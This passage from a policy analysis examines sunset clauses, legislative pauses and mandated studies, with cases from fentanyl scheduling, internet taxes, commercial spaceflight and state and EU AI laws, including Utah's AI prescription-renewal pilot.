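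| Fentanyl-related substances | Impossible to code, because the GAO made no recommendation | Weak |

In both cases with strong evidence that a study influenced legislators, the report proposed specific changes at least a year before the law expired. The reviewers also accepted the law's basic aim. Anderson wanted to keep most surveillance powers and the FDA wanted to keep the incentive, so legislators could follow their advice without giving up much. Neither case shows whether a legislature would end a popular law because a study's reviewers recommended it.

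### Why renewals depart from the findings

The fentanyl ban would have lapsed unless legislators voted to extend it, which partly explains why they did. If it had lapsed and a new variant had killed people, voters would have known to blame the legislators who let it expire. Someone serving an unnecessarily long sentence under an extended ban attracts much less attention. Voting to extend was therefore the safe choice for an individual legislator, even if the evidence for the ban was weak.

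But the default can't explain why Switzerland kept its ban on GM crops, because doing nothing would have made them legal. A default matters most when legislators are divided or busy, and a large majority can easily overcome it. Legislators can also extend a law briefly and postpone the argument, instead of renewing it properly or letting it lapse. The French extensions of video surveillance show how weak evidence can become a reason for another brief extension.

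After the first short extension in 2021, Congress made later ones easier to pass by putting each new fentanyl expiry date into a government spending bill. A member who thought the GAO's evidence was too thin could vote against the extension only by also voting against money for the rest of the government. The new dates often fell on or near funding deadlines. In December 2021, for example, a stopgap spending bill moved the expiry from the end of January to 18 February, although no new evidence about fentanyl was due in those three weeks.

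Some must-pass bills do give legislators time to consider evidence, however. Congress renewed the paediatric programmes in 2007 and 2012 alongside the industry fees that pay for much of the FDA's work. Those fees expire every five years, so the health committees knew long in advance when they would have to rewrite the law, and had time to hold hearings and draft changes. Committees don't have that time when leaders assemble a spending bill in a few days.

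Many renewal debates are also too short for anyone to discuss a study. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) collects British examples. Only four members of the House of Lords, including the minister proposing the renewal, spoke in a 2003 debate on renewing the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. Thirteen members of the House of Commons attended a 2006 debate on restrictions for terrorism suspects who had not been convicted. A Commons committee later spent 32 minutes considering a five-year renewal of the measures that replaced those restrictions.

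They put much of the blame on the wording of sunset clauses. The British and Canadian terrorism laws they examine require both houses to approve an extension but don't require anyone to consider how the powers have worked. They propose post-legislative scrutiny, in which Parliament formally examines a law's effects after it has been in force for a while. A committee that has to take evidence and publish a report is harder to rush than a vote, which a minister can get through in half an hour.

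The American legal scholar Emily Berman reached a similar conclusion about Congress. Molloy and colleagues report that she examined debates on counterterrorism laws and found that members kept relying on incomplete and sometimes misleading information, partly because they had not asked for anything better. A mandated study should help if it covers whether the powers work and how agencies have abused them. The reports British ministers had to publish every two months under the Coronavirus Act of 2020 were incomplete too. The Equality and Human Rights Commission complained that they contained minimal detail and did not address the effect on people's rights.

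Organised interests influence which findings legislators act on. Nearly everyone who bought medicine shared the cost of paediatric exclusivity, which was half a percent or less of total spending. The gains went to a few companies, and the FDA expected one product to account for 11% of the total cost. Those companies had a strong reason to lobby, while few patients would notice the difference in price. Generic drug makers had a reason to oppose the incentive because they stood to lose $10.7 billion in sales over twenty years, but they could not stop it. Congress adopted the findings that improved the programme but did not act on the one that threatened its biggest beneficiaries.

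Finally, a study may answer a question that was never the main source of disagreement. The Swiss researchers measured ecological risk, but many voters object to GM crops because they dislike industrial farming or distrust the companies that sell the seeds, so more data on soil insects won't change their minds. American civil rights groups objected to long sentences for substances that nobody had shown to be harmful, and this objection would still apply even if the ban did reduce trafficking.

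### Rejecting a study's advice for good reasons

Legislators don't have to do what a study recommends. The study body can estimate how many errors a system makes or how much a ban costs, but voters elect legislators to decide how much privacy, safety or money to give up. If every recommendation had to become law, the study body would make that decision instead. Experts also get things wrong, and circumstances can change after they finish the study.

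Canada's 2001 anti-terrorism law let police arrest people to prevent an attack and let judges compel witnesses to testify. Both powers were due to lapse in early 2007 unless Parliament extended them. A House of Commons subcommittee reviewed the powers and recommended five more years, but the opposition parties outvoted the minority government 159 to 124 and let them lapse. They argued that the powers threatened civil liberties and that the police had hardly used them, a claim anyone could check against the record. Parliament brought the powers back in 2013, after another full debate.

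In work on Australian terrorism laws cited by Molloy and colleagues, McGarrity, Gulati and Williams think it unrealistic to expect every sunset clause to end a law, because renewal is sometimes the right decision. John Finn, who found that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire, also argues against judging sunset clauses by how many laws they end. He would ask whether they produced better information and a better debate.

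Legislators who reject a recommendation after considering it leave evidence that they did not simply neglect it. Before the vote, they or ministers respond to the recommendation itself and explain whether they dispute the facts, weigh the consequences differently, or think the proposal unworkable. Britain roughly met this standard when it adopted the power to make companies keep records of people's web use. In 2015 Anderson had found no adequate case for the power and asked for a rigorous assessment if one emerged. The government made its case, and a parliamentary committee took evidence on the power before Parliament approved it. Anderson accepted that this was the kind of exercise he had recommended, although he had not evaluated the power himself.

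By the same standard, the fentanyl extensions look more like neglect. Putting a new date in a spending bill doesn't show why members thought weak evidence justified the ban, or what evidence would have persuaded them to end it. Switzerland falls in between, because its Parliament has debated GM crops at length but has never specified what finding would end the ban. Section 702 is a different problem, because Congress let it lapse over disputes that had little to do with either review.

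A law can make it harder for the legislature to ignore a study without forcing it to follow the findings. It could require the responsible minister or committee to publish a reply to each recommendation at least a month before the renewal vote, and require a separate vote on renewal with time for amendments. It could also allow an extension "to gather more evidence" only if the extension named the missing evidence, funded its collection and set a date for the results. The Swiss extension of 2010 would have met these conditions, but most of the fentanyl extensions would not. In many countries a later law could override these rules, and in the United States a spending bill could easily do so, but legislators would have to do it openly.

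## Pausing the rules instead of the technology

A pause on rules lets people use a technology freely while regulators or states wait, so it avoids the main difficulty of studying a banned product. Supporters expect this experience to show which rules, if any, are worth having. The United States has tried such pauses for internet taxes and for rules on the safety of people aboard private spacecraft. Since 2025, members of Congress have proposed the same for state AI laws.

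### The internet tax pause

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of October 1998 barred state and local governments for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access. It also barred taxes that treated online sales worse than similar sales in shops. Thirteen states that already taxed access could continue.

The Act gave a 19-member Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce eighteen months to study how governments should tax online trade. The commission finished on time, about a year and a half before the pause was due to end, but its members couldn't agree. According to a committee report from the U.S. House of Representatives (2000), the commission could include a finding or recommendation only if at least two-thirds of the members, or 13, supported it. The plan most members favoured fell short. InternetNews' *Taxing Commission Approves Report to Congress* gives the vote to send the report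 to Congress as 10 to 8, and describes complaints from members representing state interests that the report would leave out some minority views. The only formal findings dealt with unequal access to the internet, the privacy implications of taxing it, and international taxes and tariffs.

The two-thirds rule covered findings as well as recommendations, so any seven members could keep a well-supported fact out of the report because they disliked what it implied. That was a serious risk on a commission that included people from the internet industry and state officials whose governments had revenue at stake. A two-thirds rule makes some sense for recommendations alone, since Congress might want to know what a broad majority could accept.

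A month after the report arrived, the House Judiciary Committee nevertheless approved a bill containing two of the majority's key proposals, according to InternetNews' *Net Tax Moratorium Clears Legislative Hurdle*. Even so, the pause lapsed in October 2001, and Congress did not renew it until 28 November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Internet Taxation* (2007). It lapsed again on 1 November 2003, according to Maguire and Noto's *Internet Taxation* (2005). Congress revived it the following year.

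The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) lists eight extensions before Congress made the pause permanent.

| Year of the law | New expiry date | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 November 2003 | None |
| 2004 | 1 November 2007 | Covered broadband over phone lines, let states tax internet phone calls, ordered two studies |
| 2007 | 1 November 2014 | Ended the exemption for states that had dropped their old taxes |
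| 2014 | 11 December 2014 | None |
| 2014 | 1 October 2015 | None |
| 2015 | 11 December 2015 | None |
| 2015 | 22 December 2015 | None |
| 2015 | 1 October 2016 | None |
| 2016 | Permanent | Older state taxes could continue until 30 June 2020 |

The expiry date did some good at the 2004 renewal. Some states had started taxing broadband over phone lines by calling it a telephone service, and the approaching renewal gave Congress a reason to update its definitions. Congress also asked the GAO how the pause affected state revenues and broadband adoption. The GAO published its two reports in January and May 2006, well over a year before the next expiry date. But after 2007, the renewals became more like the later fentanyl extensions. At least four of the last five were part of spending bills, and one lasted eleven days.

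The internet could have grown just as fast with a small tax on access, although people who want a pause on AI rules often cite how well it did under this one. By 2013 only about 6% of people cited cost as their reason for staying offline, according to the Congressional Research Service. The thirteen states exempt from the pause offered a better test, and seven of them were still collecting a combined $563 million a year in 2014. If taxes held the internet back, access should have spread more slowly in the exempt states than in similar states without a tax.

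The tax pause was also a fairly safe experiment. The main cost was lost revenue, which one estimate put at up to $6.5 billion a year, assuming every state and local government would otherwise have taxed access. Governments could have started collecting the tax whenever the pause ended. Delaying a safety rule is riskier because people may get hurt in the meantime.

### Fifty-one flights in twenty years

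In 2004 Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) power to protect people on private spacecraft, but barred it from using most of that power for eight years, out of concern that early rules would stop companies from trying different designs. This restriction is now known in law as the learning period. Companies must tell passengers in writing about the risks and warn them that the government has not certified the vehicle. The FAA can still make a safety rule after a death, a serious injury or an event that posed a high risk of either.

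The pause was due to end in 2012. Congress extended it to October 2015 and then to October 2023. Shorter extensions followed, to January, March and May 2024 and then to January 2025. In December 2024 Congress used the annual defence bill to move the date to 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025).

SpaceNews attributes the early extensions to a lack of flights on which to base rules. Companies had expected to carry customers much sooner. In 2017, thirteen years into the pause, the FAA reported that no American company was actively flying people commercially. Companies made only 15 flights with people on board from 2004 to 2020, then 27 between January 2021 and June 2024. The total had reached 51 by May 2025. Congress had originally set the pause to expire after eight years, but the amount of evidence depended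 on the number of flights.

The one fatal accident happened in 2014, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight, killing the copilot and seriously injuring the pilot. The accident allowed the FAA to make rules despite the pause, but the agency made none. Federal investigators had not recommended any new regulations.

So few flights can't establish how safe the vehicles are. By October 2022 companies had flown people into orbit seven times without a serious accident. That record is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true accident rate as high as 35%. NASA requires the companies that carry its astronauts to show by calculation that the chance of losing a crew is no more than 1 in 270. Demonstrating that rate from experience alone would take about 800 flights in a row without a fatal accident. At the average pace from 2021 to mid-2024, those flights would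 take more than a century, and they would all have to use the same design.

Useful evidence therefore has to come from smaller events, such as a valve that sticks or a seal that wears out too soon, and the companies have the records of these events.

### RAND's assessment and what Congress did

When Congress extended the pause in 2015, it ordered an independent assessment of whether the industry and the government were ready for safety rules. The FAA hired the RAND Corporation to do it. The report was due in December 2022 and came out in April 2023, less than six months before the pause was set to expire.

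For RAND's *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, Ligor, Miller and colleagues (2023) reviewed published material and interviewed officials, companies and the organisations that write technical standards. When asked which safety standards companies were using, interviewees declined to say, citing trade secrets, security and other legal concerns. RAND was independent of the companies but had no right to see their records, so it couldn't assess any company's safety practices directly. Several interviewees said they had little insight into what companies did to protect passengers. After nearly nineteen years of the pause, the lack of information about companies' safety practices was still the most important gap in the evidence.

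RAND also had no clear standard for readiness. In 2017, at Congress's request, the FAA had listed indicators such as the amount of evidence of unsafe operations and how far companies shared safety data, but it set no targets for them. The FAA said this gave Congress "maximum flexibility", and several people told RAND that the vagueness may have been deliberate. Without targets, each side could interpret the same facts to suit itself. The companies' representatives on an FAA advisory committee argued that readiness would come only when flights were routine and frequent, which could take decades.

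The pause may even have discouraged some of the progress that was supposed to end it. Ligor and colleagues note that companies have a reason to agree on safety standards, since an accident could damage the whole industry. But agreement would also suggest that the industry was ready for regulation, so a company that wants to avoid regulation may prefer to keep discussing standards. RAND did not establish how much this slowed work on standards, but it found no sign that the pause had helped to produce them.

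RAND recommended letting the pause expire, giving the FAA more resources, and finding a way to collect safety data without disclosing companies' secrets, but it did not propose specific rules. The FAA agreed in September 2023 that the pause should end. It had set up a committee in April 2023 to advise on a rule and expected the final version to take about five years from then, so companies would have had until about 2028 to prepare.

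Companies wanted more time. A senior SpaceX executive told the Senate that premature rules could freeze the technology at an early stage and prevent safety improvements. He also said the FAA was already overwhelmed by its launch work. His concern about the FAA's workload was reasonable, and the GAO found in 2024 that the agency's space office had trouble filling posts. RAND had made its advice conditional on more resources for the FAA.

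Congress kept extending the pause, which clearly departed from the study's main recommendation, though the staffing problem gave legislators a defensible reason. They had less excuse for doing so little to improve the evidence. The Congressional Research Service notes that in the latest extension, Congress neither ordered new reports nor asked for updates of old ones. It also notes that voluntary safety data from space companies lack the legal protection that airlines' data have. A law giving the space companies' data similar protection would have dealt with one of their main reasons for not sharing it.

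### Ten years without state AI laws

In 2024 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called for a learning period for AI. The argument is that legislators can't predict which uses of AI will cause harm, so early rules will often address the wrong problems. In the meantime, courts and regulators can apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products, and learn from experience whether those laws leave gaps.

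The House of Representatives passed a version of this idea on 22 May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. For ten years, the bill would have barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) lists the main exceptions: laws that made AI easier to adopt, general laws that applied equally to other technologies, and provisions with criminal penalties. Congress and federal agencies could still have made their own AI rules.

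The text ordered no study of what happened during those ten years and did not require companies to keep records that would help Congress decide what to do at the end. Both precedents did more to gather evidence, since the internet law set up a commission and the spaceflight law came to include several mandated reports.

In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) mostly defended the proposal by pointing to the cost of compliance. State legislators had introduced the vast majority of more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, and small companies would struggle to comply with many different laws. Those costs could justify a single national rule, or no rule, even if nobody learned anything during the pause. But companies would still want the same relief in year eleven, so the argument gives no reason for the pause to end.

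In June, the Senate Commerce Committee changed the provision so that it would withhold federal broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI. On 1 July 2025, the full Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

Supporters kept trying. An attempt to put a similar provision into the annual defence bill failed in December 2025, and President Trump signed an executive order that month telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists several competing bills in Congress:

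| Bill | Effect on state laws | Evidence it would require |
|---|---|---|
| American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act | Temporarily blocks certain laws restricting AI | A federal plan, but no incident reports that the tracker mentions |
| FRONTIER Act | Blocks new state duties on developers to be open about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models | Reports of critical safety incidents, annual audits, and outside assessments of the very largest developers every six months |
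| AI Incident Reporting Act | None that the tracker mentions | Reports to the Commerce Department within seven days |
| GUARDRAILS Act | Repeals the executive order | None that the tracker mentions |

None of the four bills had moved past introduction by 3 August 2026. Any that Congress doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

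The FRONTIER Act is the most interesting of these for a legislature that wants evidence. It would replace some state rules with a federal duty to report, so the public would get evidence in exchange for the uniformity companies want. But its incident reports would cover the most advanced models, so they would reveal little about ordinary harms, such as a hiring system that rejects qualified applicants.

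### Use does not create a record

Free use gives people experience of a technology, but a legislature learns from that experience only if someone notices the harm, connects it to the technology and reports it. The number of harms that legislators hear about is roughly

reported harms = *N* × *h* × *r*,

where *N* is the number of users, *h* is the share who suffer harm, and *r* is the share of those cases that anyone reports.

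Suppose 10 million people use an AI product and legislators hear of 100 harmful cases. If people report one case in ten, the product has harmed 1,000 users, or one in 10,000. If they report one case in a thousand, it has harmed 100,000, or one in a hundred. Legislators would probably respond very differently to those two rates, but they can't tell which is right without knowing *r*, the share of cases that people report. Waiting for more people to use the product doesn't help, because with twice as many users, legislators would hear of about 200 cases and still not know the rate of harm.

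Private spaceflight has the opposite problem. Nearly everyone will hear about a fatal accident, so *r* is close to one for deaths. But *N* is tiny, so more flights would help a good deal. For AI products already in wide use, better reporting would be much more valuable than another few years of waiting.

A pause on state AI laws could make reporting worse. As examples of burdensome state laws, Frazier and Thierer chose two bills that would have required developers to file reports and undergo regular outside audits. Reports and audits cost companies money, but they are also how a legislature would find out what was going wrong. Haykel judged that the pause would probably also have voided an Illinois law that requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions. Without that notice, workers might not know that software had scored them, and could hardly report that it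 treated them unfairly.

Lawsuits would supply some evidence, because a court can make a company hand over its records, and the House text left general consumer and civil rights laws in place. But someone has to suspect harm before suing, and many companies settle without publishing what went wrong. Researchers could also buy and test AI products, but they wouldn't know how often the products harmed ordinary users.

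During a pause, Congress could suspend limits on what companies may build or sell while still requiring them to report incidents, keep records and let auditors in. Companies would still face some compliance costs, but one federal reporting form would cost much less than fifty different state forms.

The pause also needs a way for governments to act if the evidence arrives early. In the interview example, the software had a 40% chance of causing harm of 100 a year. Suppose unregulated use shows after three years whether it is harmful. A state that can act immediately avoids any further loss, while one that has to wait for a ten-year pause to end loses another 0.4 × 100 × 7 = 280 on average, unless Congress steps in. The spaceflight law reduces this risk by letting the FAA act after a serious accident or a close call, but the House text on AI had no such exception.

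### Comparing states

Opponents of the pause made a different argument about evidence. They said states are "laboratories of democracy". If Illinois regulates hiring software and Indiana doesn't, researchers can compare what happens to applicants in each state. Under a national pause, every state would have the same rules, and nobody could tell whether a different rule would have worked better.

A supporter of the pause could reply that differing state laws can also make it hard to tell what works. A company may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere because that is cheaper than making several versions of its product. People in states without the rule then get the same protection, and a comparison shows no difference even if the rule works well. States may also define AI and harm differently, so their figures won't be comparable. And a state that regulates because it has had a scandal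 may look worse than its neighbours for reasons unrelated to its law.

Which side is right depends on the rule. A law about hiring or lending mostly affects people in the state that passes it, so a before-and-after comparison with other states can work well. A law about how companies train a general model is much harder to study this way, because people everywhere use the same model. The case is therefore better for uniform rules on building the most advanced models, roughly where the FRONTIER Act would limit the states, than for a pause that also covers hiring and lending.

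Frazier and Thierer answer the "laboratories" objection that states could still have passed laws that didn't single out AI. They suggest that a state worried about biased lending could strengthen its discrimination law for all automated decision-making. But the House text covered automated decision systems as well as AI, and its exception was for requirements that also applied to comparable systems without AI. A court might therefore have decided that the pause applied to the lending law they suggest.

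The internet tax law was better designed in this respect. It blocked new taxes but let thirteen states keep the ones they had, so those states could be compared with the rest. The 2025 text would have stopped states from enforcing existing AI laws. If Congress had exempted those laws and asked every state to record complaints about hiring and lending software in the same way, it could have found out during the pause whether the laws did any good.

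## How AI laws now in force measure up

AI laws usually include either an expiry date or a mandated study, but rarely both. The table compares six measures. "Blank" means the measure's text doesn't address the point.

| Measure | Form | Expiry | Study ordered | Study body | Money | Data access | Study due | Default at expiry | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California police cameras (AB 1215) | Temporary ban | 1 January 2023 | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Police may use it again | Blank |
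| California toys (SB 867) | Temporary ban | 1 January 2031 | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Sales become legal again | Blank |
| French video surveillance | Temporary permission | 31 March 2025, now 2030 | Evaluation of the trial | Committee created by decree | Blank | Left to operators | Three months before the first expiry | Use becomes unlawful | Blank |
| Utah AI Policy Act | Temporary law that allows trials | 1 July 2027 | Research on topics the office picks | State AI office | Blank | Reports and audits of companies in trials | Every year before 30 November | The office and its trials lose their legal basis | Blank |
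| Mississippi AI task force | Study without a ban | 31 December 2027 | Review of AI risks and laws | Officials and legislators | Authorised | Blank | Every year by 1 December | The task force ends | Blank |
| EU AI Act, Article 112 | Permanent law with reviews | None | Reviews of the Act | European Commission | Blank | National authorities must supply information | Yearly, and in 2028, 2029 and 2031 | Does not arise | Commission proposes changes if needed |

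New York linked sunset and study more closely by making the end of its bans on school biometrics and large data centres depend on a study. None of the six measures in the table requires the legislature to respond to the findings.

### California's ban on face recognition in police cameras

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1215* (2019) barred police from using face recognition or other biometric surveillance on body cameras or their footage. The ban began on 1 January 2020 and ended three years later. The state Senate approved the time limit, a late change, in September 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *Police face three-year ban on facial recognition tech in body cameras*.

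The law ordered no study, provided no money and didn't require police to record anything. In December 2019, San Diego announced that it would shut down a large face recognition programme, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2023), an advocacy group. Records from that programme might have shown how often its matches were wrong, but the law didn't assign anyone to examine them.

In 2022 a bill to make the ban permanent failed in the Senate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034* (2023), an analysis of the next such bill, notes that Senate staff had neither found nor received evidence that the ban had significantly hampered police work. This is weak evidence that the ban was harmless. Police groups had good reason to supply examples of harm, but a department that had never used the technology on its cameras could hardly know which cases the technology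 would have solved.

The ban then lapsed, and the 2023 bill tried to restore it for ten years. The committee cut that to three years because the technology was changing quickly and legislators could then review any advances. But the new bill didn't order a study either, so legislators would again have had to rely on whatever outside researchers published.

Outside research provided some evidence about accuracy. A 2020 dissertation at Purdue University found error rates as high as 100% when the person wearing the camera was moving. A 2019 federal analysis of 189 face recognition programs found that some were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify people of colour than white men. Neither study could show how California police would use a match or how often they would arrest the wrong person. The ban made that harder to study because it also stopped police from asking anyone else to run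 face recognition on their footage for them. A department that wanted a university to test old footage for it would have needed an exemption.

Even a study might not have settled the argument. The bill's author thought police use of face recognition was dangerous no matter how accurate it became, because it would amount to making everyone show identification to every officer they passed. More than 50 civil rights and social justice groups supported the bill, and more than 20 law enforcement groups opposed it.

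The Assembly passed AB 1034 with 41 votes, the minimum it needed, to 17. On 11 September 2023 a senator had the bill moved to the inactive file, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1034* (2023). Legislators later replaced its text, according to ACLU California Action's *The Freedom from Surveillance Act (AB 1034)* (2024), so the ban never returned. AB 1215 fails the arrival test completely, and there was no study to follow.

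### Utah's learning laboratory

Utah's AI Policy Act took effect in May 2024 and was due to expire a year later. It created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run a "learning laboratory", a research programme that studies a few AI topics at a time and recommends legislation. In 2025 the legislature moved the expiry date to 1 July 2027 (Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025)).

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended in 2026, requires the state's AI policy office to report to a legislative committee before 30 November each year, shortly before the annual session. The office can also sign agreements that suspend particular rules for companies that want to test an AI product. Each agreement lasts up to twelve months, with at most two one-year extensions. The company has to report data and accept regular audits, and the office can end the agreement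 at any time for any reason.

The office chose mental health chatbots as its first topic. It surveyed licensed professionals, held panels and focus groups, and signed an agreement with ElizaChat, a company developing a mental health chatbot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) states that about 5% of Utah therapists reported client harm from AI. The report doesn't give the number of therapists who answered, and the figure doesn't measure what share of chatbot users were harmed, since most of them may never have seen a therapist.

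The report made three proposals, and much of their content became law or official guidance within about a year.

| The office's proposal in 2024 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Limit the sale of users' data and restrict advertising; make chatbots disclose what they are | Bill 452 of 2025 protects personal data, limits targeted advertising and requires disclosures |
| Clarify how licensed clinicians may use AI | The office published guidance for mental health providers |
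| Protect responsible developers from some legal claims | Bill 452 created a safe harbour |

This is good evidence of follow-through, because the proposals came first and the law matches them in fairly specific ways. *Chatbots in Check*, an outside analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, also links the law to the office's early work. But the same two legislators, Jefferson Moss and Kirk Cullimore, sponsored Bill 452 and the act that created the office. They had asked for the research and were ready to use it. The office also drafted legislative language with interested parties during its research, so it was partly recommending a bill it had helped to write.

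In 2025 Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy studied how people can tell whether an image, voice or document is authentic. According to the office's *Policy Work*, the findings helped inform a 2026 law on deepfakes and digital records of where content came from. The office's current topics are healthcare, liability and AI agents that act on a person's behalf.

The office has better access than most study bodies because companies need its permission. But it is less independent, since it has a mission to foster innovation and evaluates trials it negotiated, so a trial that went badly would reflect on its judgement.

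### Letting AI renew prescriptions

The best-known trial tests a system from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Utah waived requirements that would have stopped an AI program from doing this. The trial covers 191 common drugs and excludes controlled substances. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner authorises every renewal. In later phases, only a sample is checked.

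Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case. Agreement rose to 97% when approval by either physician was counted.

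The second review could only raise that figure, because no second physician checked the renewals that the first had approved, which might have included mistakes. A fairer test would send a random sample of all cases to two physicians who didn't know the system's decision or each other's. The physicians also worked for the company, though the office has since started an independent review.

Sampling will make rare errors harder to spot. If one renewal in a hundred were unsafe, a check of 100 randomly chosen renewals would find no unsafe ones 37% of the time. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits, because most measurements of benefits were planned for later phases.

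Utah also consulted its Medical Licensing Board late. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter of concern (Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026)). They wanted the trial suspended immediately and complained that they had heard about it only after it began. The office later set up a joint working group with the board.

In October Utah approved three more health pilots, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). This time the state announced outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*), which is a clear improvement on the first trial.

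On 24 November the office published draft language for permanent rules, intended for a 2027 bill. The bill would sort clinical AI by how much it does before a clinician decides, and define what counts as meaningful review (Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026)). The legislature could therefore pass rules for autonomous systems before the trials have measured how well those systems work without a doctor checking every case.

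### The EU's reviews without a sunset

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has no expiry date. Article 112, as adopted that year, instead requires the European Commission to review the Act on a schedule.

| What the Commission must review | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | Every year until 2029 | Two reviews have fallen due |
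| Gaps in those high-risk categories, transparency rules and supervision; the EU's AI Office; energy standards; voluntary codes | By 2 August 2028 | Not yet due |
| The Act as a whole | By 2 August 2029, then every four years | Not yet due |
| Enforcement | By 2 August 2031 | Not yet due |

In mid-2025 the Commission asked the public whether either list needed changing. The Article also requires the Commission to send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council each year, but sets no consequence for failing to do so.

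A review clause is worth having because the Commission evaluates laws mainly when legislation requires it to. Unlike a sunset clause, it also doesn't risk letting good rules lapse because legislators were busy. But nobody loses anything if a review is late or superficial. The Commission also has a stake in the result, because it proposed the AI Act and its AI Office enforces part of it. The first review of the whole Act comes five years after it entered into force, a long time for a law about AI.

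### Task forces in the American states

American legislators often order a study without banning anything. Rowell (2026), in *Legislative Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Advisory Bodies*, examined 16 bills and resolutions from the 2025 session in 13 states and territories. These measures proposed or governed task forces, councils and similar bodies that could advise but not make or enforce rules. Most of the bodies would last 12 to 24 months.

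The full table from the Kansas Health Institute (2026) lists four of the 16 as enacted, six as pending and six as failed. One of the failed bills became part of another Virginia bill that passed. Alaska's proposed task force was supposed to report by 31 January 2026 and expire two days later, but the bill to create it was still pending in mid-February.

The bodies have broad assignments. West Virginia's must recommend a definition of AI, find public uses for it, suggest protections for civil liberties and consumer data, write model school policies and assess the effect on jobs. Its members may produce a helpful overview, but they probably won't collect much new evidence. Texas came closest to requiring data collection, with a bill that would have made state agencies report their automated decision systems, but the bill failed.

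Guam has the best timetable. Its task force must deliver three progress reports and a preliminary set of rules before its final report, which is due 18 to 20 months after the first meeting. The task force dissolves at 24 months. To get an extension, it must explain in writing what the extra time would produce, and legislators must approve it.

When one of these bodies expires, the study ends but the law on AI stays the same. Nobody gains a market or loses a power on that date, so there is little pressure to read the report. But a poor report also can't end a useful ban. A study without a ban makes sense when people already use the technology widely or when existing research can answer the question, as it largely could for Maine's data centres.

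### Findings that go out of date

A study of AI may be correct and on time but cover a model that companies have stopped selling, a problem that hardly arises with assault weapons or GM beet. Doctronic's physicians judged 31% of the system's refusals overly cautious, and the company said it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The published agreement rates wouldn't necessarily apply to the tuned system.

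The formula for the value of a study therefore needs another factor. Let *v* be the share of findings still valid when the law expires. The value becomes

P(arrives) × P(informative) × P(used) × *v* × min(*qH*, (1 − *q*)*B*) a year.

In the interview example, the study was worth 37.5 over ten years. If *v* is 0.5, its value falls to 18.75. This assumes that an outdated finding is worth nothing, which may be too generous, because a reassuring result from an old model could lead legislators to allow a riskier new one.

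It also assumes that any finding still valid at expiry stays valid for ten more years. If half the remaining findings instead went out of date every fifteen months, *v* would be 0.5 at expiry, because the three-year timetable leaves fifteen months between the last observation and the end of the ban. *v* would keep falling afterwards, so the study would be worth only about 3.4. The pilot that let a tenth of the market use the software would gain about 2.7 and cost 4, so it would no longer be worth running.

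The extra factor also makes a sunset clause riskier. In that example, a temporary ban that lapses whenever the study fails is worthwhile only if the study has more than a one-in-four chance of success. If success depends on four equally likely steps instead of three, the probability each step needs rises from about 0.63 to 0.71.

Some findings stay valid much longer than others. A body camera will keep producing wide-angle footage from a moving officer, as the California committee pointed out, but recognition software can improve every year. The Purdue dissertation warned that better cameras and software might close the gap it had found. Similarly, a finding about how four-year-olds form attachments should stay valid longer than a count of one toy's unsafe answers. Legislators should spend most of a slow study's budget on people and institutions, and use quick, repeatable tests for the product.

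#### Shorter cycles or continuous reporting

One response is to shorten the cycle. If the lag from the last observation to the vote fell from fifteen months to five, *v* would rise from 0.5 to 0.79 at the same rate of ageing. But a shorter-lived law doesn't automatically have a shorter lag, and the earlier timetable left a two-year law no time for observation. Frequent expiry dates also make it easy to keep passing brief extensions, as Congress did with fentanyl-related substances. Short cycles work better with a permanent body such as Utah's office, which doesn't have to start over each time.

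Continuous incident reporting can reveal a new fault long before the next scheduled study. The EU's AI Act, for example, will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within fifteen days of learning of them. But reports alone can't establish a rate of harm, and they are least useful under a ban, when there are few lawful users to report anything.

A combination seems better than either alone. The legislature can order one slow study of the lasting question, collect incident reports from places where the product is legal, and repeat the laboratory tests for each major new version. If the repeated tests raised *v* from 0.5 to 0.9, and valid findings again lasted ten years, they would add 15 to the value of the original study.

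### Evidence before rules, or rules that produce evidence

Most people in this debate say they want evidence-based policy, but they disagree about what the law should do while the evidence is missing.

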